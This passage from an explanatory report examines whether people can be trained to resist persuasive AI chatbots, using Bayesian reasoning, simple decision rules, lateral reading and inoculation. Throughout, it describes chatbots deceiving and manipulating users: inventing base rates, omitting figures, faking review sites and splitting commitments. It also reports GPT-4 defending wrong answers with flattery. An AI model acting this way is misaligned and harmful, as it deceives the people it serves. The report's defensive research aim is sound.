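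Their experiment probably overstates the effect of the class, because it had no untrained group and the students answered the same two questions twice on the same day. *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* (Pighin, Ghin and Tentori, 2026) shows that practice alone can improve accuracy. In that study, 256 people in the UK solved a series of problems already written in natural frequencies. Some also got highlighted text or an animation, and learned whether each answer was right. Across all the groups, accuracy rose from about 40 percent to about 65 percent, and it was still about 60 percent 8 to 10 days later. The people who only practiced improved about as much as the others. This is encouraging because practice is easy to provide, but the later tests reused the numbers from the first one, and nobody had to convert percentages into counts.

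### Using the method against a chatbot

None of these experiments involved an AI persuader. The closest work tests other kinds of training. Orchinik and Rand tested short warnings in two experiments with 3,208 people, and *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) examines AI literacy training. We can therefore only infer from classroom and online tests whether natural-frequency training reduces a chatbot's influence.

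The calculation should carry over well, since it is the same whoever supplies the figures. In the Regensburg experiment, law students and medical students each did about as well on problems from the other field as on problems from their own. Hoffrage and colleagues taught people to solve simple problems with one test and then gave them harder ones. People solved 81 percent of the problems that combined two tests, but only 40 percent of those in which a test had three possible results.

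The method could also be useful in politics. Suppose a campaign chatbot praises a plan to stop benefit payments to anyone flagged by a fraud-detection program. The chatbot writes that the program catches 90 percent of fraudulent claims and flags only 9 percent of honest ones. If 1 percent of claims are fraudulent, then 89 of every 98 flagged claims are honest. A voter who works this out may still support the plan, but she will know that most of the people it affects have done nothing wrong.

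Noticing that a claim calls for this calculation is probably harder than doing it. Participants in the training studies knew they were solving a probability problem, and nobody was trying to distract them. Feufel and colleagues let students take as long as they wanted, and the Regensburg students could sketch their diagrams on paper. A persuasive chatbot may make half a dozen claims in one message, and only one may need checking. No experiment has tested whether trained people would pick it out.

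A persuader can also leave out a figure. Suppose the company's chatbot tells the woman about the 90 percent detection rate and the 9 percent false alarms but not how common the condition is. She gets stuck at the second step, because she can't divide her 1,000 women into two groups. Her chance of having the condition could be almost anything:

| Women her age who have the condition | Her chance after a positive test |
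|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1% |
| 1 in 100 | About 9% |
| 1 in 10 | About 53% |
| 3 in 10 | About 81% |

The training can still protect her, because getting stuck shows her which figure is missing. She can ask how many women her age have the condition, and put off buying anything until she knows. But the training studies gave people all the figures they needed, so they can't show whether training helps anyone notice a missing one. Trainers could easily add problems with a missing figure to their courses, and researchers could test them.

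The training gives much less protection if the chatbot invents the base rate. Suppose it writes that 20 percent of women her age have the condition, when the real figure is 1 percent. She imagines 1,000 women, of whom 200 have it. The test detects 180 of them and gives a false alarm to 72 of the other 800. She reasons correctly from these numbers and concludes that her chance is 180 in 252, or about 71 percent, when it is really 9 percent. She may feel surer of the answer because she worked it out herself, although no study has tested this.

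The chatbot can get this result with a true figure. Perhaps 20 percent of the women whom doctors refer to a specialist clinic have the condition, but those women have symptoms, unlike women who took a home test out of curiosity. So she needs to ask which group a figure describes as well as whether it is correct. She knows from the method to check the base rate, but she has to look outside the conversation to do it.

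Forgetting the arithmetic may matter less than forgetting other parts of the training, because a calculator or an AI system with no stake in the sale can do it once a person knows what to ask. The students whom Steckelberg and colleagues retested had mostly forgotten the calculation but could often still lay out the figures, which is the step that exposes a missing base rate. Courses against AI persuasion might therefore spend less time on division and more on asking how many people are in each group and where the numbers come from.

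People who mastered natural frequencies could still be influenced in ways that don't depend on statistics, such as by the charm of the secretly biased assistants that Sabour and colleagues tested.

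## Can simple decision rules withstand an adaptive persuader?

Nobody can check every claim a chatbot makes, but people can follow a simple rule about when to stop and check before acting. An AI persuader can defeat a rule that depends on something the persuader controls, such as how detailed or well supported its claims look. Rules about what is at stake and how long to wait are harder to defeat, although nobody seems to have tested them against a persuasive chatbot.

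### Why ignoring information can help

Psychologists use the term "fast-and-frugal heuristic" for a simple rule that ignores some information by design. Such a rule is less prone to overfitting (mistaking coincidences for patterns), especially when there are few past cases to learn from.

Suppose the voter remembers five conversations with chatbots, has since found out which ones misled her, and looks back for warning signs. Take a feature that has nothing to do with honesty and turns up in half of all conversations, such as bullet points. There is a 1 in 32 chance that it appeared in all the conversations that misled her and none of the others. If she considers 20 such features, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47 percent. She would then have a warning sign that fits all five conversations but is useless for the next one. If she picks a single sign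 in advance, for a good reason, she is much less likely to mistake a coincidence for a warning sign, though she misses whatever she would have caught with the other signs.

Research on lie detection has directly compared relying on one sign with relying on several. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent $900 million on a program that trained airport staff to watch passengers for 92 signs. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead had people judge only how detailed a statement was. Across their studies, people who judged honesty however they liked did no better than chance, while those who rated only detail could tell lies from truth. In the last study, with 405 people, rating detail alone gave correct answers 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for rating detail along with other signs.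 The choice of sign mattered a great deal. When people rated how often speakers looked away, which many wrongly believe is a sign of lying, their ratings barely separated liars from truth-tellers.

### A decision tree for a chatbot's advice

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. At least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision, and both answers to the last question do. Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues give an example from emergency medicine in *Re-thinking Decision-Making in Cybersecurity*. If an unconscious patient is breathing, first responders put them in the recovery position; otherwise, they start resuscitation at once.

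Someone deciding whether to act on a chatbot's advice could ask three questions:

1. Is the decision hard to undo? If not, go ahead.
2. Does anyone gain if I agree? If not, go ahead.
3. Has a source outside the chat confirmed the advice? If so, go ahead. If not, don't act.

As an example with invented numbers, imagine 1,000 conversations in which a chatbot recommends something, 50 of them manipulative. Assume that most manipulative chatbots push for decisions that are hard to undo, because those are the most profitable, and that most sound advice concerns small matters.

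| Where the user leaves the tree | Manipulative (50) | Sound (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo: she goes ahead | 10 | 760 |
| Nobody seems to gain: she goes ahead | 4 | 95 |
| An outside source confirms it: she goes ahead | 4 | 76 |
| No outside source confirms it: she doesn't act | 32 | 19 |

She catches 32 of the 50 manipulative conversations and wrongly rejects 19 pieces of sound advice. Ten of the 18 she misses concern decisions she can reverse later.

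The tree also saves her work, because the first two questions settle 869 of the 1,000 recommendations and leave only 131 for which she has to seek outside confirmation. If she skipped those questions and checked all 1,000, with the same rates of confirmation, she would catch about 44 manipulative conversations but also reject 190 pieces of sound advice. Few people would keep up that much checking.

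### Can people learn and remember such rules?

The bookkeeping course in which business owners kept their money in two drawers is good evidence that ordinary people can adopt simple rules. In *Keeping It Simple*, Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014) tested the course with 1,193 clients of a bank in the Dominican Republic that lends to very small businesses. They randomly offered clients five weekly three-hour classes on rules of thumb, a six-week course in standard accounting, or no training.

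At least a year later, clients in the rules group were 6 to 12 percentage points more likely than untrained clients to report good practices, such as keeping records and separating business cash from household cash. Because people may report what their teachers wanted to hear, the researchers also checked the clients' figures for contradictions, such as higher sales in a bad week than in an average one. Half of the untrained clients made at least one such error, and the rules reduced that share by about 9 percentage points.

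The standard course had little detectable effect. But across all clients, most of the differences between the two courses were small enough to be due to chance, so the result is weaker than summaries often suggest. The rules had a clearer advantage among clients with less education or the poorest bookkeeping. Simple rules may therefore suit some of the people who get little from natural frequencies.

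Extra practice didn't seem to be the reason. Drexler and colleagues sent trainers to the businesses of half the clients in each course to review the material, and found no significant further improvement. They concluded that simplicity mattered more than repetition.

A shopkeeper with two drawers sees the result every month, and nobody is trying to make her rule fail. It is harder to remember a rule in the middle of a conversation. Research on phishing, in which criminals send legitimate-looking messages to get passwords or money, illustrates the problem. *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions* argues that people often fail to recall their security training while answering email, which would help explain why current training has small and short-lived effects. Lawson (2025), in *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing*, describes a study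 in which people spotted fewer suspicious messages when they were multitasking. Well-timed reminders, such as pop-ups, improved detection considerably.

A manipulative chatbot won't display a helpful pop-up reminder, so the user needs one of her own. She could form what psychologists call an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if this happens, then I will do that." For example, she might decide, "If a chatbot asks me for money, then I will close the chat and decide tomorrow." The request then reminds her of the rule.

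Herzog and Hertwig cite school programs in which students picture a goal and the main obstacle to it, then make an if-then plan for dealing with the obstacle. This short training can improve self-control and academic skills such as reading. But the students were trying to overcome obstacles to their own goals and faced no AI persuader.

### When the persuader learns the rule

Simple rules work as long as the signs they rely on stay reliable. Doctors don't change a disease's symptoms by learning to look for them, but a chatbot's operator can change the chatbot's behavior after finding out what users look for.

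Suppose the operators of the manipulative chatbots in the example learn about the third question, so they set up review sites and invent experts for users to find. Of the 36 manipulative conversations that reach that question, 28 now appear to have outside confirmation, up from 4. The user catches 8 of the 50 manipulative conversations, down from 32. She still rejects the same 19 pieces of sound advice, which now make up most of her rejections (19 of 27, compared with 19 of 51 before).

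*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) reports a similar collapse with real people. Participants rated how detailed true and invented personal stories were. The true stories scored 0.30 standard deviations higher, a small difference but better than chance. The difference disappeared (−0.04) when a language model rewrote the invented stories for readers who would be judging detail. When the model rewrote them to fool a computer classifier instead, judging by detail worked about as well as before (0.36).

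A persuader may not even need to know the rule. In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model rewrote the stories simply to seem truthful, and the remaining difference (0.21) could have been chance. All of these experiments used fixed written stories, so they can't show what happens in a conversation, where a chatbot could also adjust to the user's replies.

People have had similar trouble recognizing text written by AI. In a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, people judged whether job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles were written by AI. They relied partly on language features that didn't distinguish AI text from human text, according to the literature review in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová et al., 2025).

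Newer results show that people can do better at detecting AI text. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Participants who were told after each pair whether they had chosen correctly became more accurate and better at judging when they were likely to be right. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that these frequent users detect AI text accurately.

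Exposure to AI text alone doesn't seem to be enough to teach people to detect it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) notes that seeing more mixed human and AI content online doesn't improve detection and may make AI text seem more human. A likely explanation is that people scrolling through a feed never find out which text AI wrote, whereas frequent ChatGPT users know what it wrote.

But these skills can go out of date. Milička and colleagues mention an experiment in which people found GPT-3's text harder to recognize than its predecessor's, and their own participants practiced on a model from 2024. Spotting AI text also does little for someone who already knows she is talking to a chatbot and needs to know whether it is misleading her.

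### Rules about stakes and delay

A rule can depend on what the chatbot asks for rather than how it writes. Schaltegger and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can learn to get around popular rules, but point out that a phishing attacker, whatever the story, eventually has to ask for a password, a payment or a download. They sketch a decision tree that an employee could apply to any request, whether it comes by email, text or phone. The employee asks whether the action is open to everyone, whether a superior has approved it, whether existing procedures cover it and whether the requester's identity checks out, and grants the request if any answer is yes. They offer the tree only as an illustration and didn't test it.

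The same idea could repair the tree for chatbot advice. Suppose the user replaces the question about outside confirmation with a fixed rule that she leaves the chat and waits a day whenever a decision is hard to undo and someone gains from it. She postpones all 36 manipulative decisions that reach this point, and the operators' fake review sites no longer get her to act immediately. She also postpones 95 sound decisions, and the next day she still has to decide which advice to follow. It is unknown how often waiting a day would lead her to reject the manipulative advice.

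Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) include delay in a broader set of rules in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*. Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. They worry that regular chatbot users may gradually become more confident and ask narrower questions without noticing. They identify four points at which a user could step in.

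| Point | Trigger | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a chat | You are about to use AI for a task that could have consequences | Decide whether the AI is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and consult an independent source if the decision has real-world impact |
| Checking your confidence | You feel very confident, or an answer seems unusually smooth or persuasive | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or ask for the same content in another style and compare your reactions |
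| Noticing drift | You keep rephrasing the same question, or it is time for a regular review, such as once a week | Pause, or ask for alternatives, unusual cases and reasons why the current framing might mislead you |
| Acting | You are about to act on a judgment that AI helped you form, especially if the stakes are more than trivial | Make an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and for major decisions wait or take a second look |

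Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose simple decision rules but do not test them. They call for experiments on whether such rules work and whether their effects last with repeated use.

The main examples are general-purpose assistants that tend to agree with the user, and some of the rules would work less well against a chatbot with a hidden agenda. Asking for the strongest counterargument makes sense with an ordinary assistant, but a persuader can supply a weak one. A feeling of confidence is also an unreliable trigger, because the persuader can influence it, and a user it has misled may just feel well informed. The rules for starting a chat and for acting are more reliable. For example, a user can tell that she is about to spend money, whatever the chatbot has written.

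A persuader can still try to change how she answers the questions. If it convinces her that she can cancel a contract at any time, signing will seem easy to undo even when it isn't. In the example, if this worked in half of the manipulative conversations that would otherwise have led her to wait, she would postpone 18 decisions instead of 36. The persuader could also divide a large commitment into steps that each seem reversible, such as a free trial, then a saved payment card, then an upgrade. And she may not realize that anyone gains from her decision, as with the secretly biased assistants that Sabour and colleagues tested.

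A cruder rule, such as "I never pay more than $50 on the day a chatbot suggests it," leaves less room for argument because it requires no judgment about what is reversible or who profits. But she will sometimes miss a genuine offer that expires that day, and an operator can still stay under the limit by asking for $49.

Rules of this kind also protect actions better than beliefs. They suit purchases, donations and requests for personal data, where people have a clear moment to stop. A voter whose opinion of a candidate shifts during a chat has no such moment and may not notice the shift. Her vote may be weeks away, so she will wait with or without a rule, but waiting may not undo all of the chatbot's influence.

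## Do source-checking skills work on a chatbot?

Waiting a day protects a person's beliefs better if she uses the time to check what the chatbot told her. Professional fact-checkers have a quick way to check websites, and students can learn it in a few hours, although many still make mistakes afterward. The method works less well on chatbots because a chatbot's general reputation is a poor guide to any single claim it makes, and because it can make far more claims than anyone has time to check. A person can still check the few claims that matter most, but she should do it outside the conversation.

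### How fact-checkers read

Historians evaluate documents for a living, but suspect websites fooled them far more easily than they fooled professional fact-checkers, according to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*. The fact-checkers used lateral reading, which goes roughly like this:

1. Leave the site almost at once, before reading it closely, and open new browser tabs.
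2. Search for the person or organization behind the site.
3. Look over the whole page of search results before clicking on any of them.
4. Find out who funds the site, whether journalists have investigated it and whether reputable sites confirm its claims.
5. Decide whether the site deserves more time, and only then go back and read it.

*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "click restraint" for the habit of looking over the search results before clicking on one. This is useful because website owners can push their pages up the rankings, so the top result isn't necessarily the most reliable.

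Both habits are part of a broader skill, choosing what to ignore and where to direct limited attention, which Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) call critical ignoring in *‘Critical Ignoring’ May Be Just as Vital as Critical Thinking*. They argue that carefully analyzing a worthless source already gives its makers the attention they wanted. Besides lateral reading, they recommend not replying to trolls and reducing distraction from one's devices, for example by turning off notifications.

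A lesson plan in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) shows why appearances are a poor guide to reliability. Students first look at the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a dot-com address, a plain design and prominent requests for money. These might make them suspicious, but when they search, they find that GiveWell, which rates charities, considers the foundation highly cost-effective. They then look at a post about malaria in which a doctor with more than 280,000 followers gives a specific fact and a link. When they search for him, they find that he sells dietary supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him several times about illegal medical claims. A chatbot's fluent, well-organized prose is an equally poor guide, since it reads much the same whether the content is true or false.

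### What happens when people learn it

Wineburg and colleagues tested six such lessons in the high schools of an urban district in the American Midwest. In a required government class, 271 students took the 50-minute lessons over three months, while 228 followed the usual curriculum. Both groups completed six tasks before and after the lessons. In one, they evaluated a website about climate change sponsored by fossil-fuel companies. In another, they judged whether a photo from an anonymous user was good evidence of what it supposedly showed. In a third, they chose between a well-sourced Wikipedia entry and a less trustworthy page with a university web address.

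After about five hours of teaching, the students doubled their scores, which means they had started with about a quarter of the possible points, since Andrews reports that they ended with only half. They would still have misjudged many sources. Because the doubling is measured against their own earlier scores, some of it could have come from having already taken a similar test.

Wineburg and colleagues had already revised the lessons once, after a pilot with 441 students. They found that the most important improvement would be to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, so they spent more of the time on lateral reading. This fits the evidence from bookkeeping classes that people do well with a few simple rules.

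Other courses have changed how students check sources. In *Lateral reading* (2021), 87 college students took four one-hour modules as part of an online course. Only 3 of them read laterally beforehand, compared with 67 afterward. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied a curriculum that 2,278 middle and high school students completed, some of them in classes with a matched comparison group, in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*. McGrew (2023) reviewed such programs and found evidence of improvement at ages from elementary school to adulthood.

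In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lateral reading and three older approaches to judging sources. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, so a typical trained person would score higher than about 66 percent of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effects, and training worked better when people practiced on the open internet.

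The results varied widely, however. Fendt and colleagues calculated that the effect in a similar study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one program in seven would do no good or make people slightly worse. The average also combines several outcomes, including whether people knew how to check a source, whether they searched and whether they reached the right verdict. People could get better at knowing how to check a source without getting better at reaching the right verdict.

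Shorter training for the general public has been less successful. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* describes a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned to look up news outlets, and another learned to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both types of training slightly improved discernment, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, including the untrained one, and the training no longer had a detectable advantage.

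In the German trial, lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims increased trust in trustworthy ones. This result is still encouraging, because neither technique seems to have made people suspicious of everything.

Motivation also affects how well people check sources. Panizza and colleagues ran two online experiments in which 5,387 people judged whether a Facebook post about science was valid and could leave the page to look things up. In the first experiment, some people saw a pop-up with tips on lateral reading and click restraint, while others could double their small fee by answering correctly. Both groups checked more, but the money improved accuracy overall, whereas the tips helped only when people didn't know the source. So some people check poorly because they see little reason to make the effort, and a friendly chatbot gives them even less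 reason to check.

### Looking up a chatbot

The participants in these trials checked websites, news outlets and social media posts, so applying the results to chatbots involves some guesswork. Lateral reading saves time because a reader can learn something about everything on a site from one search. If a newspaper has a good record, its reader can give some credit to every claim in an article without checking any of them.

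A chatbot's record is much less informative. The same model can explain tax law correctly and then invent a senator's vote. Its accuracy also depends on its instructions. GPT-4o became less accurate when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to persuade with facts and evidence. A voter who looks up the model behind a campaign chatbot would learn nothing about the chatbot's instructions.

She can still look up the operator. If she finds that the texts come from a firm working for the candidate, she knows she is reading advocacy. This takes one search per conversation and is probably the most direct use of lateral reading against a chatbot. It fails if the operator hides its aim, so a search that turns up nothing bad about an assistant is weak evidence that the assistant is neutral.

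Otherwise she has to check claims one at a time, which is a somewhat different skill. Fendt and colleagues excluded studies that taught only claim-checking, so their average of 0.42 may not apply here. The group in the German trial that learned to search for a claim is a closer match, and its gains were small.

Chatbots often cite sources, which gives readers something else to look up, but a citation can mislead them in a new way. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point. The claim actually came from a video that impersonated the magazine, which had never published it. Someone who looked up Le Point would have found a real magazine and might have believed the claim for that reason.

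It makes sense, then, for a fact-checker to change her usual order with a chatbot's citations. She should first open the cited page to check that it exists and supports the claim, and then look up who published it. Citations that don't support the claim are fairly common. Abu-Fadel mentions a paper from Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited pages didn't support about 11 percent of the factual claims in the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results.

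### How much checking is enough?

If a conversation contains 20 factual claims and each takes 90 seconds to check, checking them all takes 30 minutes, which is probably longer than the conversation itself. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 claims in a typical conversation. Checking those would take about 55 minutes, and hardly anyone will spend that long on a text message about taxes.

She could instead check a few claims chosen at random. If a quarter of the claims are false, 5 are false and 15 are true. The chance that the first claim she picks is true is 15 in 20, and the chance that the second is also true is then 14 in 19. The chance that she finds at least one false claim in two checks is therefore:

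1 − (15/20 × 14/19) ≈ 0.45

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of checks.

| Claims checked | Time | Chance of finding at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 minutes | 25% |
| 2 | 3 minutes | 45% |
| 3 | 4.5 minutes | 60% |
| 5 | 7.5 minutes | 81% |
| 8 | 12 minutes | 95% |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 100% |

The first few checks are the most useful. Checking five claims takes a quarter as long as checking them all and gives her about a four-in-five chance of finding a false one. If she does, she won't know which of the other claims are false, but she will have good reason to stop relying on them.

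These figures assume that every check gives the right answer. If she recognizes only half of the false claims she checks, her chance of catching at least one with two checks falls from 45 to about 24 percent. That recognition rate may be realistic for many people, given that the high school students earned only half the points after their course.

Finding no errors in a couple of checks is also only weak evidence that a chatbot is accurate. In a hypothetical group of 200 chatbots, 100 make 1 false claim among the 20 in a typical conversation, and the other 100 make 5. Checking two random claims from one conversation with each chatbot would find no errors for 90 of the more accurate chatbots and about 55 of the less accurate ones. A chatbot that passes both checks therefore has about a 62 percent chance of being one of the more accurate ones, up from 50 percent before the checks.

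Random checks are a reasonable way to judge the chatbot as a whole, but if she has a decision to make, she would usually do better to check the claims that decision depends on. Suppose the chatbot told her that the candidate would cut her property tax by $400 and that the opponent voted to close her local hospital. If only those two claims would change her vote, she can check both in three minutes and disregard the other 18, which applies critical ignoring to a conversation instead of a website.

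However, it is hard to disregard the 18 claims she didn't check, and they may still leave her with a better impression of the candidate, even if she couldn't say why. The two claims she did check could both be true even if the chatbot left out that the tax cut would also close the library. Checking claims protects her against false statements, but it does little against a one-sided selection of true ones unless she also searches for the other side's case.

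### Checking inside or outside the chat

Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study that suggests the easiest way to check a chatbot's claim, asking it whether it is sure, is a bad idea. Researchers followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

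When the consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 often defended the answer even when it was wrong. At first it added statistics and other supporting information. If they kept pushing, it apologized, flattered them and assured them it was making an effort, but did not change its conclusion. After further challenges it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its credibility and attempts to build rapport.

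The consultants were using GPT-4 as an ordinary assistant with no hidden agenda. An AI persuader would presumably defend its position at least as hard. But pushing back was only correlated with getting more persuasion, and the consultants may have pushed hardest when GPT-4's answer was weakest. GPT-4's replies also don't show how often it talked the consultants into a worse decision. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may concede more readily.

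Checking a chatbot's claims takes time, which gives the user another reason to leave the chat. If each reply contains about six claims, asking "Are you sure?" adds about six more, which take another nine minutes to check.

A user who doesn't reply to the chatbot can still argue back in her head or on paper, so this need not conflict with Tomaino's suggestion that people are easier to persuade when they don't argue back. The advice not to feed trolls rests on a similar idea, since a reply mostly gives the other side another turn.

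Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat, and a test by NPR in August 2026 gives some idea of where to check them. According to Abu-Fadel, NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, had based the questions on false stories promoted by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots identified the false premise.

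| Where NPR looked | Result |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | Failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%) |
| First page of search links | Failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%) |
| AI summaries above the links | Failed more often than the links, although most of the 62 summaries debunked the story |

Google's summaries appeared for all but three questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers NPR counted as failures still contained useful context and links.

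The comparison between chatbots and search links is not exact, because NPR counted a page of links as a failure only if all the relevant ones gave false information. A page with one accurate link and several false ones therefore passed, although a hurried reader might click on a false one. For someone without click restraint, the links could fail more than 15 percent of the time. The summaries make restraint harder because they offer an answer before the reader has seen any links.

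A second, independent chatbot can be a reasonable way to check the first. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that he often starts with chatbots when a subject is outside his expertise, partly because they can find corrections written in other languages. However, the chatbots in NPR's test were general-purpose assistants, so their good results are no reason to trust a campaign's own chatbot. Two chatbots may also repeat the same mistake if both rely on the same web pages, so the sources are still worth opening.

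Checking is likely to work less well for obscure claims. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others on false stories with little credible coverage. AI models rejected 93 percent of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of the rest. A campaign chatbot that talks about a state legislator's record will often make claims that no fact-checker has examined. A voter who wants to know whether the legislator voted to close a hospital may have to look up the vote herself.

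## Does learning to spot manipulation techniques improve judgment?

If nobody has checked a claim, a person can still look at how the speaker argues for it. Games and short videos make people better at recognizing common manipulation techniques. Psychologists disagree about whether this training also makes people better at telling true claims from false ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from headlines and social media posts rather than conversations with AI, and the training mostly covers techniques that a persuasive chatbot doesn't need.

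### How inoculation works

Most of this training grew out of inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. A vaccine uses a weakened virus to prepare the body for the real one, and McGuire thought a weakened argument could prepare the mind for a stronger one. When the target is misinformation, researchers also call this prebunking. It has three steps:

1. Warn people that someone may try to change their minds. The aim is to create what psychologists call threat, the recognition that one's view is open to attack.
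2. Show them a weakened example of the misleading argument.
3. Explain what is wrong with it, or have them work it out.

According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, people need enough threat to start building a defense, but threat beyond that threshold doesn't necessarily make them more resistant.

McGuire's experiments used beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some people first saw weakened counterarguments, while others read only supporting arguments or had no preparation. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang et al., 2026) reports that a strong attack on the belief had less effect on the people who had seen the counterarguments. Supporting arguments may have helped less because they give people no practice in answering an objection. But showing people weakened counterarguments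 could protect false beliefs as well as true ones. For example, a campaign could use this method to help its supporters dismiss accurate criticism.

Inoculation can target a single issue. In an experiment described in *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, researchers warned people that some political actors try to mislead the public about climate change, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation they were about to see. Newer versions target manipulation techniques instead, in the hope that people will recognize them on any topic. Inoculation can also be passive, where people are given a ready-made refutation, or active, where they do some of the work themselves.

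The best-known active example is Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) describes how it works. The player runs a fake news operation and chooses which stories to post. Meters show her follower count and credibility, and she loses if her credibility drops to zero. To win, she has to use six techniques, earning a badge for each: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarizing groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling.

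Videos usually teach people to spot manipulation passively. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) mentions a set of 90-second videos on techniques such as emotional language, scapegoating and false dichotomies. The video on false dichotomies, which pretend that only two options exist, uses a harmless example from *Star Wars* in which Anakin Skywalker tells Obi-Wan Kenobi that anyone who isn't with him is his enemy. A voter who remembers the scene may notice the same technique when a chatbot tells her to support a candidate's tax plan or watch the local schools close.

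### More suspicion or better judgment?

Suppose a person looks at 100 misleading posts and 100 fair ones before training. She flags 60 of the misleading posts and 30 of the fair ones as manipulative. After training, she flags 75 of the misleading posts. Whether the training improved her judgment depends on how many of the fair posts she now flags.

| | Misleading posts flagged | Fair posts flagged | Correct judgments out of 200 |
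|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 130 |
| After training, if she is only more suspicious | 75 | 45 | 130 |
| After training, if her discernment has improved | 75 | 30 | 145 |

A study with only misleading posts couldn't distinguish the two cases. The extra suspicion would also do more harm in everyday life than the table shows. If she sees 19 fair posts for every misleading one, she wrongly flags 285 more fair posts for every 15 extra misleading ones she catches.

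Signal detection theory separates two effects of training. It assumes that each post seems more or less misleading to the reader, who flags it if that impression passes some threshold. Training can improve discrimination by making misleading posts seem more different from fair ones. It can also just lower the threshold for flagging, which changes what psychologists call response bias.

A common measure of discrimination is d′. To calculate it, researchers convert each share of flagged posts into a position on a bell curve (z) and subtract:

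- Before training: z(0.60) − z(0.30) ≈ 0.78
- More suspicious: z(0.75) − z(0.45) ≈ 0.80
- Better discernment: z(0.75) − z(0.30) ≈ 1.20

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke argue in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that the simpler method of subtracting one share or average rating from the other can give misleading results. Suppose the person in the example became so suspicious that she flagged 90 of the misleading posts. If her d′ stayed at 0.78, she would also flag about 69 of the fair ones. The gap would shrink from 30 to 21, and her discernment would seem to have worsened even though only her threshold had changed.

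### The case against the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this approach to data from five published studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19. They measured discrimination as the chance that a player rates a random true item as more reliable than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score. They concluded that when the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination but made players more likely to call both kinds of item false.

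In one experiment, 96 people played Bad News, and their discrimination between true and false items went from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance. They also became clearly more likely to call items false in general. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, discrimination improved from 0.88 to 0.91, but the researchers had invented the false items, while the true ones came from major news events that many players would already have known about. Discrimination also improved in an experiment with Go Viral!, but it improved among people who played Tetris instead, too.

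New experiments have mostly supported this criticism. In *Mixed news about the Bad News Game*, four teams of psychology students tested the game with more true tweets than an earlier study had used. All four found that the game reduced belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as it reduced belief in false ones.

An experiment with 1,002 people in India seemed a clear success, with discrimination between true and false headlines rising by 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterward, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. Discrimination barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72. It didn't improve among those who saw the headlines in the original order either,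 so easier headlines may not explain the earlier result. Each set had only eight headlines, two of them true, so a few odd items could have a large effect on any of these results.

### The replies

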